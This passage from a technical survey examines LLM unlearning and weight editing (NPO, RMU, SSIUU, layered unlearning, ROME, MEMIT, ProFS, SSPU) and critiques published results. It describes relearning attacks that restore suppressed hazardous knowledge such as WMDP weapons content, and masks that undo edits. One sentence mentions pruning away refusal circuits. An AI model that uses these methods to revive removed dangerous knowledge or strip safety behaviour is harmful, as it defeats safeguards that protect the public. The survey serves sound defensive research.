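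Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On TOFU, their versions of NPO were the first methods to give reasonable results when the model had to forget half of the authors or more. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the weighting prevents unbounded optimisation. However, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) left NPO out of their own TOFU results in *Erase or Hide?* because the model tended to collapse.

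Gradient ascent and NPO both act on output probabilities, and like an output penalty they leave open which internal changes produce the new output. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, acts on the internal representations instead. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, RMU pushes the model's vector for each token of a forget text towards one fixed random vector, and holds the vectors for retain texts near their original values. With $h_\theta$ for the residual stream at a chosen layer, the loss is

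$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is a random vector of length 1, $c$ scales it to set the target for the forget texts' activations, $D_r$ is the retain set and $\alpha$ is the weight of the second term. The later layers receive the same meaningless input for every forget text, so they can't produce the right answer.

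RMU is thus an activation penalty in the loss, and it can change very few weights. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested a version that changes only layers 5, 6 and 7. The layers after them keep whatever they store about the forgotten subject, and a later change that restores normal activations could make that information usable again.

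### Relearning from related texts

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on texts related to the forgotten content that don't contain the answers. One test used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons. They removed the answer options so the model had to write its own answers, and GPT-4 scored the replies to 70 questions from 1 to 10. To make the relearning texts, they found public articles on the subjects of 15 questions and had a GPT model write general background paragraphs from those articles.

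| Unlearning method | Zephyr-7B, unlearned | Zephyr-7B, relearned | Llama-3-8B, unlearned | Llama-3-8B, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.27 | 6.20 | 2.41 | 4.00 |
| Gradient difference | 1.29 | 6.13 | 1.00 | 3.03 |
| NPO | 1.29 | 4.97 | 1.38 | 3.47 |

The original models scored 5.92 and 3.69, so the retained effect for Zephyr is −0.06 after gradient ascent and 0.21 after NPO.

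Some relearned models scored higher than the originals, so the scores may reflect more than recovered knowledge. Training on background articles can teach a model to write more relevant replies whether or not it ever knew the answers, and Hu and colleagues don't report how the same articles affect a model that never had the knowledge.

Their test with a Harry Potter novel gives stronger evidence. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat until it had memorised an excerpt, unlearned the excerpt, and then fine-tuned the model on general facts about three characters. GPT-4 wrote the facts, which contained no text from the excerpt. The model was then given the first half of an 80-word passage and had to write the second half. Its average overlap with the true text was 0.84 before unlearning, 0.03 after NPO and 0.72 after relearning. With gradient ascent, the overlap was 0.19 after unlearning and 0.78 after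 relearning. General facts about characters are not enough to reconstruct a novel's exact wording, so most of that text must still have been in the weights.

An artificial experiment shows how related text can have this effect. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of common names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then unlearned the male names until the model never wrote the pair. They next fine-tuned it on lists that broke off at "Anthony". After 17 steps, the model wrote "Mark" next in every test if the pair had originally appeared seven times, in 23% of tests if three times, and in none if once. Unlearning had made both names improbable but left the link between them in place. Fine-tuning on "Anthony" can't have taught the model to write "Mark", because the pair never came back when it had originally appeared only once.

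Longer unlearning made relearning harder in two other tests, one on TOFU and one on Harry Potter names, as one would expect if longer unlearning pushes the logits further down. Hu and colleagues also conclude that unlearning with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, is easier to reverse than unlearning all the weights. Their WMDP scores don't clearly support this, since Zephyr reached 5.1 to 5.2 when they had used LoRA and 5.0 to 6.2 when they had changed all the weights. After unlearning with RMU, relearning easily restored the model's multiple-choice answers, but Hu and colleagues couldn't get it to complete sentences about the forgotten content.

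### Recovering facts that the retraining never mentions

Suppose a model has unlearned the birthdays of 100 invented people. A researcher retrains it on 80 of the birthdays, and it then gets all 80 right. This doesn't show that the information survived unlearning, because the retraining supplied the answers. But if the model also gives the correct birthdays of the other 20 people, that information must have survived in the weights, since the retraining didn't include it.

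*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) builds its test on this idea, measuring accuracy on held-out facts. Relearning speed means little without a comparison model that never had the knowledge, but accuracy on held-out facts can be compared with chance, since a model without the information can only guess.

The test also comes with an exact definition of removal. Take a question that nobody could answer from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method has removed the answer if the final weights would have been no different, apart from random variation in training, had the other year been correct. In the notation of information theory,

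$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $U(\theta)$ are the weights after unlearning, and $I$ is the mutual information, which is zero when one quantity says nothing about the other.

By this definition, a model that reliably avoids the right answer has not lost it. If the model always picks 1949 because 1948 is correct, anyone who knows about the unlearning can infer the true date from its mistakes. Gradient ascent risks this because it trains the model to give the correct answer a lower probability.

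Deeb and Roger used three sets of facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They split each set into five parts of 157 questions. After making the model unlearn all five parts, they retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. They used plain text for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining, so that a method couldn't succeed by suppressing the facts in only one format.

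The methods tested were gradient difference, RMU, and training on texts that state each wrong answer to a question as fact. The results include only models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other material. After retraining, these models' accuracy on the held-out part was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

This percentage doesn't correct for guessing. With four options, a model that scored 70% originally and 61.6% after unlearning and retraining has a recovery rate of 88%, but a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, which counts as a recovery rate of 36%. Counting only accuracy above chance, the recovery rate in this example is 81%. Deeb and Roger also chose the learning rate that gave the best accuracy on the held-out questions, which raises the results a little. Correcting for either issue would still leave the three methods far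 from effective.

Passing the test is less conclusive than failing it. Different retraining might still recover the facts, and some unlearning methods make a model hard to fine-tune at all, which keeps knowledge hidden without removing it. The facts used for retraining must also be independent of the held-out ones, or the retraining will teach the model some of the held-out answers. To guarantee independence, Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays and then applied unlearning to them. Their results suggest that unlearning looks more durable for facts learned in fine-tuning than for facts learned in pretraining. Benchmarks like TOFU, which first teach the model facts about invented writers, may therefore make unlearning methods look better than they are.

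### Inhibiting neurons and the SSIUU penalty

Yang, Kim and colleagues offer an explanation for these recoveries and a penalty meant to prevent them. They argue that common unlearning methods leave the neurons that produce a fact in place and train other neurons, which they call spurious unlearning neurons, to inhibit them.

In an invented example, one neuron adds 3 to the score of "Paris" after a question about the capital of France. An unlearning method could reduce this contribution to zero, or leave it at 3 and make a second neuron subtract 3. The model gives the same answer either way, but in the second case, any later training that weakens the subtracting neuron brings back the answer "Paris".

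To tell the two apart, Yang, Kim and colleagues estimate the influence of each neuron $i$ on the correct answer:

$$A_i = h_i \times \frac{\partial P_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

Here $h_i$ is the neuron's activation and $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the answer. Every coordinate of the vectors inside the attention and feed-forward parts counts as a neuron. If a neuron has activation 2 and each extra unit of activation raises the probability by 0.1, its influence is 0.2, which is roughly how much the probability would fall if its activation were zero. If a neuron has activation 3 and each extra unit lowers the probability by 0.1, its influence is −0.3, meaning it makes the answer less likely.

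They compared these influences before and after unlearning in the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2. Erasure should reduce positive influence, but most methods increased negative influence much more than they reduced positive influence. Gradient difference reduced positive influence only in the last layers. The added negative influence appeared mainly in the parts of attention that determine which tokens draw on which others, so it may work by cutting the link between a person's name and the facts about them.

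The measure can exaggerate this growth. The slope of a probability with respect to its logit is $p(1-p)$, which rises from 0.07 to 0.22 as the probability falls from 0.92 to 0.33. Unlearning that lowers the probability by this much would therefore triple every neuron's measured influence, positive and negative, even if no neuron had taken on a new role. This may be why Yang, Kim and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that some positive influences rose.

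Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a regulariser to the gradient-difference loss $L_{\text{GD}}$:

$$L_{\text{GD}}(\theta_t) + \lambda \sum_{i \in I^-} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_f} \big(A_i(\theta_{t-1}) - A_i(\theta_t)\big)^2$$

The set $I^-$ contains everything with a negative influence at step $t$, and the penalty grows when any of those influences changes between steps. Training that can't easily add inhibition has to lower the answer's probability by weakening what supports it. To save computing time, the regulariser calculates an influence for each weight instead of each neuron by multiplying the weight by its gradient. Differentiating that product takes second derivatives, but a standard shortcut keeps the extra computation to about that of one more gradient.

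This penalty differs from Anand and Getzen's distance bonus in two main ways. It depends on how a weight affects a particular answer, whereas the bonus counts movement in any direction. It is also part of the loss, because in the reward it would cancel, since SSIUU calculates the influences on a fixed forget set rather than on the sampled replies.

However, the formula allows inhibition to build up slowly, because it compares each influence with its value one step earlier, not its original value. If an influence changes by 1 in a single step, the penalty is 1, but the same change spread evenly over 100 steps gives penalties that total only 0.01. In the published algorithm, the two influences also come from different batches of examples, so the formula also penalises differences between the batches.

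### What the recovery scores mean

The main test used FaithUn, a set of 664 questions about celebrities that models know from pretraining. Yang, Kim and colleagues made the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 unlearn 5% of the questions, or about 33. They then retrained the models either on 10% or 30% of the forgotten questions, testing them on the rest, or on 1,000 everyday instructions from Alpaca. The scores are percentages of correct answers after retraining.

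| Method | Llama, 10% | Llama, 30% | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, 10% | Qwen, 30% | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 73.3 | 16.7 | 52.6 | 66.7 | 63.6 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 42.9 | 23.3 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 47.9 | 18.2 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 42.1 | 46.7 | 23.8 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 29.4 | 13.0 |

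SSIUU has the lowest score in every column, but each question has three options, so random answers would score 33%. Yang, Kim and colleagues stopped unlearning once accuracy fell to that level, and they ran the retraining tests only on the questions each model got wrong after unlearning. Every model therefore starts at 0%, and its score can rise to about 33% just because retraining changes its answers at random.

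Yang, Kim and colleagues conclude that harmless fine-tuning on Alpaca brings back forgotten knowledge in most models, but none of the Llama scores exceeds 33.3%. Among the Qwen models, the one unlearned with gradient ascent scores clearly above chance, and the one unlearned with a version of DPO scores slightly above it, at 36.4%. Retraining on forgotten questions gives better evidence, since scores of 68% or 75% are hard to reach by guessing.

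The low SSIUU scores are just as ambiguous. After retraining, a model that had lost the facts might score 33%, or it might keep giving the same wrong answers and score close to zero. A model that still had the facts but suppressed them with a strong inhibitor could also score close to zero.

The question sets are also small. Retraining uses 10% of the questions, which is only two or three, and the test set has perhaps 20 to 30. On 20 questions with three options, scores from random guessing have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Each result averages three runs but uses the highest score reached during retraining across several learning rates, which favours lucky guesses. NPO's 3.5-point disadvantage on Llama is less than one question.

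SSIUU did less damage than the method it builds on. Llama's accuracy on other celebrity questions fell from 89.2% to 84.7% with SSIUU, to 81.0% with gradient difference, and to 58.4% with gradient ascent. Qwen's accuracy rose slightly with SSIUU, from 74.8% to 75.9%, but fell to 62.1% with gradient difference.

A check of Llama's middle layers supports SSIUU better than the recovery scores do. Yang, Kim and colleagues used the logit lens to test whether each layer favoured the right answer over a random wrong one. A model without the knowledge should favour the right answer half the time. After gradient difference, layers 18 to 27 favoured it only about 20% of the time, so the weights still carried information about which answer was correct, and the model used that information to steer away from it. After SSIUU, the figure was close to 50%. The penalty also reduced the growth in negative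 influence, but this is weaker evidence because the training was designed to do that.

TOFU scores measure word overlap with the right answer. Llama scored 90.4 before unlearning, and random wrong answers score 19.7. After retraining on 10% of the forgotten questions, the score was 31.8 with SSIUU, 45.4 with gradient difference and 88.0 with RMU. Some of the rise could be new learning, since the 40 questions concern two authors and one answer can reveal part of another, but new learning can't plausibly explain RMU's near-complete recovery. Retraining on Alpaca instead had little effect, with scores of 21.1 for SSIUU and 20.3 for RMU.

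SSIUU shows that a penalty on the influence of individual weights can shape unlearning without ruining the model, at least in two small models and for a few dozen facts. The result depends on choosing $\lambda$ carefully. On FaithUn, 0.001 worked, but 0.0001 left the model easy to retrain and 0.01 reduced accuracy on other questions. Showing that the penalty removes facts would require a larger set of independent questions and a comparison model that had never learned the answers.

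### Preparing a model for retraining

Other methods try to make unlearning last by taking the later retraining into account. Fan and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where a small change in any direction leaves the loss low. With forget loss $\ell_f$ and retain loss $\ell_r$, it solves

$$\min_\theta \Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le r}\, \ell_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta)\Big]$$

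The inner maximum stands for an attacker who may move the weights by a distance of up to $r$. For small $r$, the worst move is a step of length $r$ along the gradient of the forget loss, so the first term is approximately

$$\ell_f(\theta) + r\,\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell_f(\theta) \rVert$$

Training therefore lowers the forget loss and its slope together. Each update first takes the attacker's step and then calculates the gradient from there.

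Fan and colleagues added this to NPO and tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing gets 25% right. They retrained each model on texts from the forget set.

| Retraining | NPO | NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 texts, one pass | 43% | 30% |
| 40 texts, one pass | 61% | 50% |
| 60 texts, one pass | 63% | 55% |
| 20 texts, three passes | 63% | 41% |

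The advantage shrinks from 13 points with 20 texts to 8 points with 60, although it largely persists when the attacker repeats the same 20. The formula protects the model only within a distance $r$ of its weights, and training on more varied texts probably moves the weights out of that region in a direction that restores the knowledge. A larger $r$ might help, but at ten times the chosen setting the perturbations interfered with the unlearning itself.

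One can also simulate the retraining in full. During unlearning, the software fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker might, measures how much the copy has recovered, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will recover less. If $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, the aim is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[\ell_f(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta)$$

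Sharpness-aware minimisation is close to the special case in which the attack is one short step. Fan and colleagues cite Tamirisa and colleagues' work as an example of the fuller version, which uses meta-learning, or training weights for how well they will respond to later training. The average covers only the simulated attacks, so the method may not protect against an attacker who uses another data set, another learning rate or more steps. The formula also does not require the knowledge to be removed. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Che and colleagues tested several defences, including this one, and found that none consistently withstood relearning.

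Unlike SSIUU, Qian and colleagues accept that unlearning works by inhibition and try to create several separate inhibitors, so that if retraining disables one, others still work. Their method, layered unlearning, splits the forget set into parts A, B and C. The model first unlearns A while training keeps B and C intact, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. The first stage should produce an inhibitor that affects only A, because the model must still retain B and C.

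The test used Zephyr-7B and WMDP, with layers added to RMU. The attacker retrained the model on either multiple-choice questions or plain text about the subject. Each figure is the model's accuracy on a part of the data left out of that retraining.

| Retrained on, tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, text | Layered RMU, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
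| B, A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| A, B | 41% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| A, C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |

An attacker who has only questions from C recovers almost nothing about A. If the attacker has questions from A instead, the layers don't protect C, and accuracy on C was slightly higher with them than without. The inhibitors should produce this result, because retraining on A disables every inhibitor that covers A, including the one it shares with B and C. A defender would therefore have to guess which part an attacker is least likely to have and unlearn it first.

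Training on plain text weakened the barrier considerably. Plain text may reverse RMU's changes to the representations more directly, as Qian and colleagues suggest, or it may teach more, since questions in the standard version of WMDP share information, as Deeb and Roger found. Layering also helped a variant of NPO, where the protection worked partly in both directions. The method needs careful tuning at every stage, and each added part gives the model another set of facts that it must learn to treat differently from the rest.

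### Starting from other weights

All of these methods begin with weights that contain the unwanted knowledge. Distillation instead starts from random weights and trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the unlearned model, the teacher. The student's only training data is the teacher's text or output probabilities. Knowledge that an inhibitor blocks completely doesn't affect those outputs, so the student can't learn it from them.

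The block has to be complete, though, because the student can learn any answer that the teacher still occasionally gives. After gradient difference, the model steered away from the right answer in its later layers. If a teacher does this and it shows in its final probabilities, the student can learn the avoidance, and with it which answer is correct. Distillation also takes far more compute than a short round of unlearning, because the student needs enough training to rebuild everything the developer wants to keep.

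Filtering the data before pretraining is the natural comparison, because exact unlearning tries to imitate a model that never saw the unwanted facts. Deeb and Roger consider it impractical to repair an existing model by filtering the data and pretraining again, given the size of the data. A filter can also miss passages, and the model may infer a missing fact from others that remain. An attacker can still teach a filtered model the content later, but has to supply the facts. In Deeb and Roger's test of unlearning, by contrast, teaching the model four-fifths of the facts was enough to bring back most of the rest.

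Unlearning may have to do more than remove information to match a model that never saw the data. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, compared image classifiers after unlearning with classifiers retrained without the deleted pictures. They prove that two models with identical outputs can produce different outputs after one more training step if they represent the inputs differently.

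For example, suppose two models score each picture with $w \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ is the picture's internal representation and both models have $w = (1, 0)$. Both represent picture Q as (0, 1), but the first represents picture P as (1, 0) and the second represents it as (1, 1). Both give P a score of 1 and Q a score of 0, so a test of their outputs could not distinguish them before further training. A training step that raises P's score then adds a tenth of P's representation to $w$. Q's score stays at 0 in the first model but rises to 0.1 in the second.

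Dolgova and colleagues also construct a case where deleting a tiny share of the data changes what a model should learn. In the full data, a useful signal points one way in most examples and the opposite way, more strongly, in a few. The two cancel, so the model relies on an easier shortcut. A model retrained without those few examples learns the signal and hardly uses the shortcut. Unlearning by giving the deleted examples random labels never makes the model switch from the shortcut to the signal. If the deleted examples are 1% of the data, the shortcut remains about 50 times as strong as the signal. Gradient ascent does make the model switch, but under some conditions it takes almost as long as retraining.

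Weakening selected neurons can't by itself add a feature the original model never had. SSIUU's training on the retain set might add one, but its penalty doesn't encourage this.

To see whether this matters in practice, Dolgova and colleagues removed 20% of the pictures from CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset, and applied eight unlearning methods to a small vision transformer. They then froze each model's internal layers and trained a new output layer on the retained pictures and half of the deleted ones. The more a model's features differed from those of the retrained models, the more its accuracy on the deleted pictures differed from theirs, whether higher or lower.

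They also trained new output layers to recognise flowers. The retrained model reached 90.3% and the original model 89.7%, but the model unlearned with random labels reached only 75.5%. Since the original model did well without forgetting anything, this second test measures damage from unlearning and gives little evidence of whether the deleted pictures are gone.

For one of the methods, Dolgova and colleagues went beyond correlation by editing the representations. Adding the missing features recovered most of the lost accuracy on flower and pet pictures, while adding random features did not. Adding the missing features and also removing those that the retrained models lacked brought the model's relearning closer to theirs. These edits required the retrained models as a guide, which a developer who needs unlearning doesn't have. Nobody has yet shown that the same measure predicts relearning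 in language models.

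## Editing chosen weights directly

In reward training and unlearning, a developer specifies a goal, and gradient steps determine which weights change. In a direct edit, the developer calculates a weight change and adds it to the model in one operation. Researchers developed such edits to replace single facts and have since used related calculations to reduce behaviours such as abusive language.

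### ROME and MEMIT

ROME, short for rank-one model editing, is the method Hase and colleagues used when they found that locating a fact hardly helps to change it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It alters a single feed-forward layer, whose output is $Wk$. The list $k$ holds the activations of the layer's neurons, and the columns of the matrix $W$ are their value vectors. ROME treats $W$ as a store that returns a particular output for each pattern of activations. (Papers on ROME call the pattern a key and the output a value, so both words refer there to the whole layer and not to one neuron.)

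Suppose the model should place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a language model that isn't a transformer, describes essentially these steps:

1. Choose a layer and find the last token of the subject, here "Needle".
2. Record the activation pattern $k_*$ at that token.
3. With the weights frozen, use gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's own output.
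4. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$.

Many matrices would satisfy the last step. ROME picks the one that least disturbs the layer's output on ordinary text:

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

Here $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over a large body of text, so it records which activation patterns are common. The new matrix is $W + \Delta$.

A layer with two neurons and two output coordinates is enough to show the calculation. The first coordinate supports "Seattle" and the second "Paris". The neurons' value vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the subject activates both neurons at 1, which gives the output (2, 1). Step 3 finds that (0, 3) would produce the new answer, so the output has to change by (−2, 2). Suppose also that the two neurons are uncorrelated in ordinary text and that the first has nine times the average squared activation of the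 second. Then $C^{-1}k_*$ is proportional to (1/9, 1), and the formula gives

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 & -1.8 \\ 0.2 & 1.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table compares this edit with one that ignores ordinary text and splits the change evenly between the neurons.

| Activation pattern | Original output | After an even split | After ROME |
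|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the edited subject | (2, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| (1, 0), common elsewhere | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.8, 0.2) |
| (0, 1), rare elsewhere | (0, 1) | (−1, 2) | (−1.8, 2.8) |

ROME puts nine-tenths of the change into the neuron that other texts seldom use, so the edit disrupts the rare pattern more than the common one.

The change has rank one because both columns of $\Delta$ are multiples of (−2, 2). In a real model, a single edit therefore moves all of a layer's value vectors along one line, each by its own amount. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern to identify edited layers.

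Plain fine-tuning can also insert a fact, but it doesn't protect what the model knows about neighbouring subjects. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on new facts, the model gave the new answer every time but got nearly 90% of the questions about those subjects wrong.

MEMIT extends the calculation to many facts at once. If the columns of $K$ are their activation patterns and the columns of $R$ are the output changes they need, the update is

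$$\Delta = R K^\top (C + K K^\top)^{-1}$$

where a coefficient inside $C$ now sets how strongly to protect ordinary text. The result is a compromise and needn't satisfy any fact exactly. With the single fact and the $C$ of the example, the output moves only 53% of the way, to (0.95, 2.05), which still favours "Paris". MEMIT also divides the change among several neighbouring layers. Its rank can be as high as the number of facts, so the update isn't necessarily low-rank when someone inserts 10,000 of them.

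### Whether the old fact is gone

A model edited to give a new answer may still have the original fact in its weights. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this by deleting some of the edited weights. They trained a single mask, a pattern of ones and zeros that keeps or deletes each entry of an edited matrix, to work across 3,000 ROME edits or 1,000 simultaneous MEMIT edits. They then applied it to edits of other facts and counted how often the original answer became more probable than the inserted one.

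| Method and model | Entries deleted | Unseen edits reversed | Perplexity: original | Edited | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 17.8 | 44.5 | 25.7 |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 | 10.0% | 79% | 9.5 | 9.6 | 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen 2.5 | 15.3% | 68% | 7.4 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 17.8 | 17.9 | 19.0 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 | 8.8% | 78% | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen 2.5 | 7.9% | 70% | 7.4 | 7.7 | 7.7 |

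The mask can't have learned thousands of answers about subjects absent from its training data, so most of the original facts must have survived the edits. The mask may have reversed some edits just by favouring the most common answers for these relations, since the unseen edits use the same ten types of relation as the training edits. But the masked model's most probable next token also matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of cases, which is harder to achieve by favouring common answers.

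Holmov and colleagues argue that edits work by drowning out the old fact. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer contribute about 35 times as much to the answer's score as usual. Attention in later layers then amplified this signal, while the later feed-forward layers behaved much as before. The mask removed most of the amplification. Applying it during editing cut ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%. The researchers conclude that edits need the masked weights, but since some edits still succeeded, those weights can't be strictly necessary.

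A single ROME edit more than doubled GPT-2 XL's average perplexity, and in extreme cases pushed it above a million. MEMIT barely affected the same model even when it edited 1,000 facts, but damage accumulates when edits are made in sequence. *MetaKE* (2026) reports that 3,000 edits to Llama 3, in batches of 100, brought MEMIT's scores on several general tasks close to zero. *SCAN* (2026) reports a similar collapse after 2,000 edits. Both papers promote rival methods, but their results agree. AlphaEdit, a relative of MEMIT that restricts each change to directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, held up much better in the *MetaKE* test.

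### Edits aimed at behaviours

A behaviour such as bitterness has no single subject token and no single correct answer, so $k_*$ and $v_*$ are undefined. Other calculations need only examples of the behaviour.

Task arithmetic treats a fine-tuning run as a direction in weight space. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on bitter reviews, which changes its weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_{\text{bitter}}$, and then subtracts the difference from the original:

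$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{bitter}} - \theta_0)$$

The weight difference between the fine-tuned copy and the original can be subtracted without knowing which weights produce bitterness, but it contains everything the copy learned. If fine-tuning raised the logit for bitterness by 3 and the logit for discussing films at all by 2, then subtracting the difference with $\alpha = 1$ lowers both by roughly those amounts. Fine-tuning a second copy on kind reviews and subtracting only the difference between the two copies should cancel much of the change they share. This assumes that effects add up linearly, which becomes less safe as $\alpha$ grows.

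Projection is more selective. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, propose a method called ProFS, which needs pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. At each chosen layer it subtracts the model's internal vector for the non-toxic sentence from that for the toxic one. It then removes the component of each difference along the average non-toxic vector, which mostly represents punctuation and common words. Singular value decomposition finds the directions $u_1, \dots, u_k$ along which the remaining differences are largest, and the edit deletes those directions from every value vector in the layer:

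$$W_{\text{edited}} = \Big(I - \sum_{j=1}^{k} u_j u_j^\top\Big)\, W$$

Projection turns the value vector (3, 4), whose first coordinate is its toxic component, into (0, 4). A loss regulariser that shrinks only that component would eventually produce the same vector, but projection does so without training.

The number of directions matters. With 500 pairs and GPT-2, the first two directions promoted swear words, but the third promoted words such as "disclaimer" and "opinion", and the fourth "nation" and "continent". Deleting all four would therefore remove vocabulary that has nothing to do with abuse. Errors in a direction also matter. If the estimated direction is 10 degrees off, towards the useful coordinate, (3, 4) becomes about (−0.59, 3.37), so the toxic part overshoots zero and the useful part shrinks by 16%. Uppaal and colleagues bound the error in the whole set of directions by

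$$\frac{C_k\,\lVert G \rVert}{\sigma_k}$$

where $G$ is the noise in the differences, $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the weakest genuine toxic direction, and $C_k$ is a constant.

They present ProFS as a relative of DPO. At the start of DPO training, the model equals its reference, and the gradient of the loss is

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)\big]$$

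DPO's first step follows an average difference between preferred and rejected texts, including any noise. ProFS starts from similar differences but keeps only the strongest directions. Uppaal and colleagues report that ProFS needs orders of magnitude less data than DPO and is less affected by mislabelled pairs. However, the similarity holds only for DPO's first step, and each of its many later steps starts from a changed model.

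In their study of DPO and toxicity, Yang and colleagues subtracted a single direction, a scaled toxicity probe, from the last layer's residual stream in four models. This reduced toxicity by 50% as much as DPO did in Mistral-7B, 63% in Llama-3.1-8B, 70% in GPT2-medium and 94% in Gemma-2-2B. In Llama, it raised log perplexity from 1.94 to 2.72, about as much as DPO did. Subtraction during generation does not change the weights, so these figures are only a rough guide to the effect of projecting the value vectors.

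Pruning sets chosen weights or neurons to zero. To choose them, the developer needs a score for how much each one contributes to the unwanted behaviour and how much to everything else. Deleting a neuron removes its whole contribution, including the useful part that a projection would keep. Holmov and colleagues' mask is an example of pruning. It deleted 8.8% of one MEMIT-edited matrix in Llama 3.2, which reversed most edits but raised perplexity from 10.8 to 12.5. Switching off the refusal circuits in *SafeEvo* was also pruning.

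Sparse autoencoders can supply directions that people find easier to interpret. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, used one to make Gemma-2-2b-it forget hacking knowledge. Their method, SSPU, requires a trained autoencoder, a forget set and a retain set. It ranks the autoencoder's features by how strongly they respond to the forget set, then builds one subspace from the most responsive features and a second from the least responsive. Training pushes the model's activations on forget texts towards a random vector in the second subspace, whereas RMU uses an unrestricted random vector. SSPU is therefore a loss-based method guided by a projection, and it trains for up to 500 batches.

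One of its loss terms is almost the reverse of Anand and Getzen's bonus. If $p - p_0$ is how far the weights have moved and the columns of $U$ span the responsive subspace, the term is

$$\lambda\,\big\lVert (I - UU^\top)(p - p_0) \big\rVert^2$$

If only the first coordinate belongs to the subspace, a move of (3, 4) incurs a penalty of $16\lambda$. The distance bonus would reward the same move for its length of 5, regardless of direction.

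| Gemma-2-2b-it | Hacking questions | General knowledge | Truthfulness | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.6% | 56.8% | 49.2% | 43.8% |
| RMU | 27.1% | 56.0% | 47.1% | 39.8% |
| SSPU | 23.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 42.1% |

Random guessing scores 25% on the hacking questions. The original model scored only a little higher, and SSPU reduced its score to chance. SSPU also kept the score at or below 25% when the questions were set inside role play or stories. Wang and colleagues describe the unresponsive subspace as orthogonal to the responsive one, but they build the two separately, which doesn't guarantee orthogonality. Some of what they push activations towards may therefore still overlap with the forgotten topic.

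### Inserted facts under later fine-tuning

*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of whether edits survive fine-tuning, covering 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of successful answers before and after fine-tuning on commonsense reasoning, for 1,000 edits on zsRE, a set of factual questions.

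| Model | Editing method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 78% | 44% | 81% |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 93% | 55% | 25% |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 51% | 47% | 10% |
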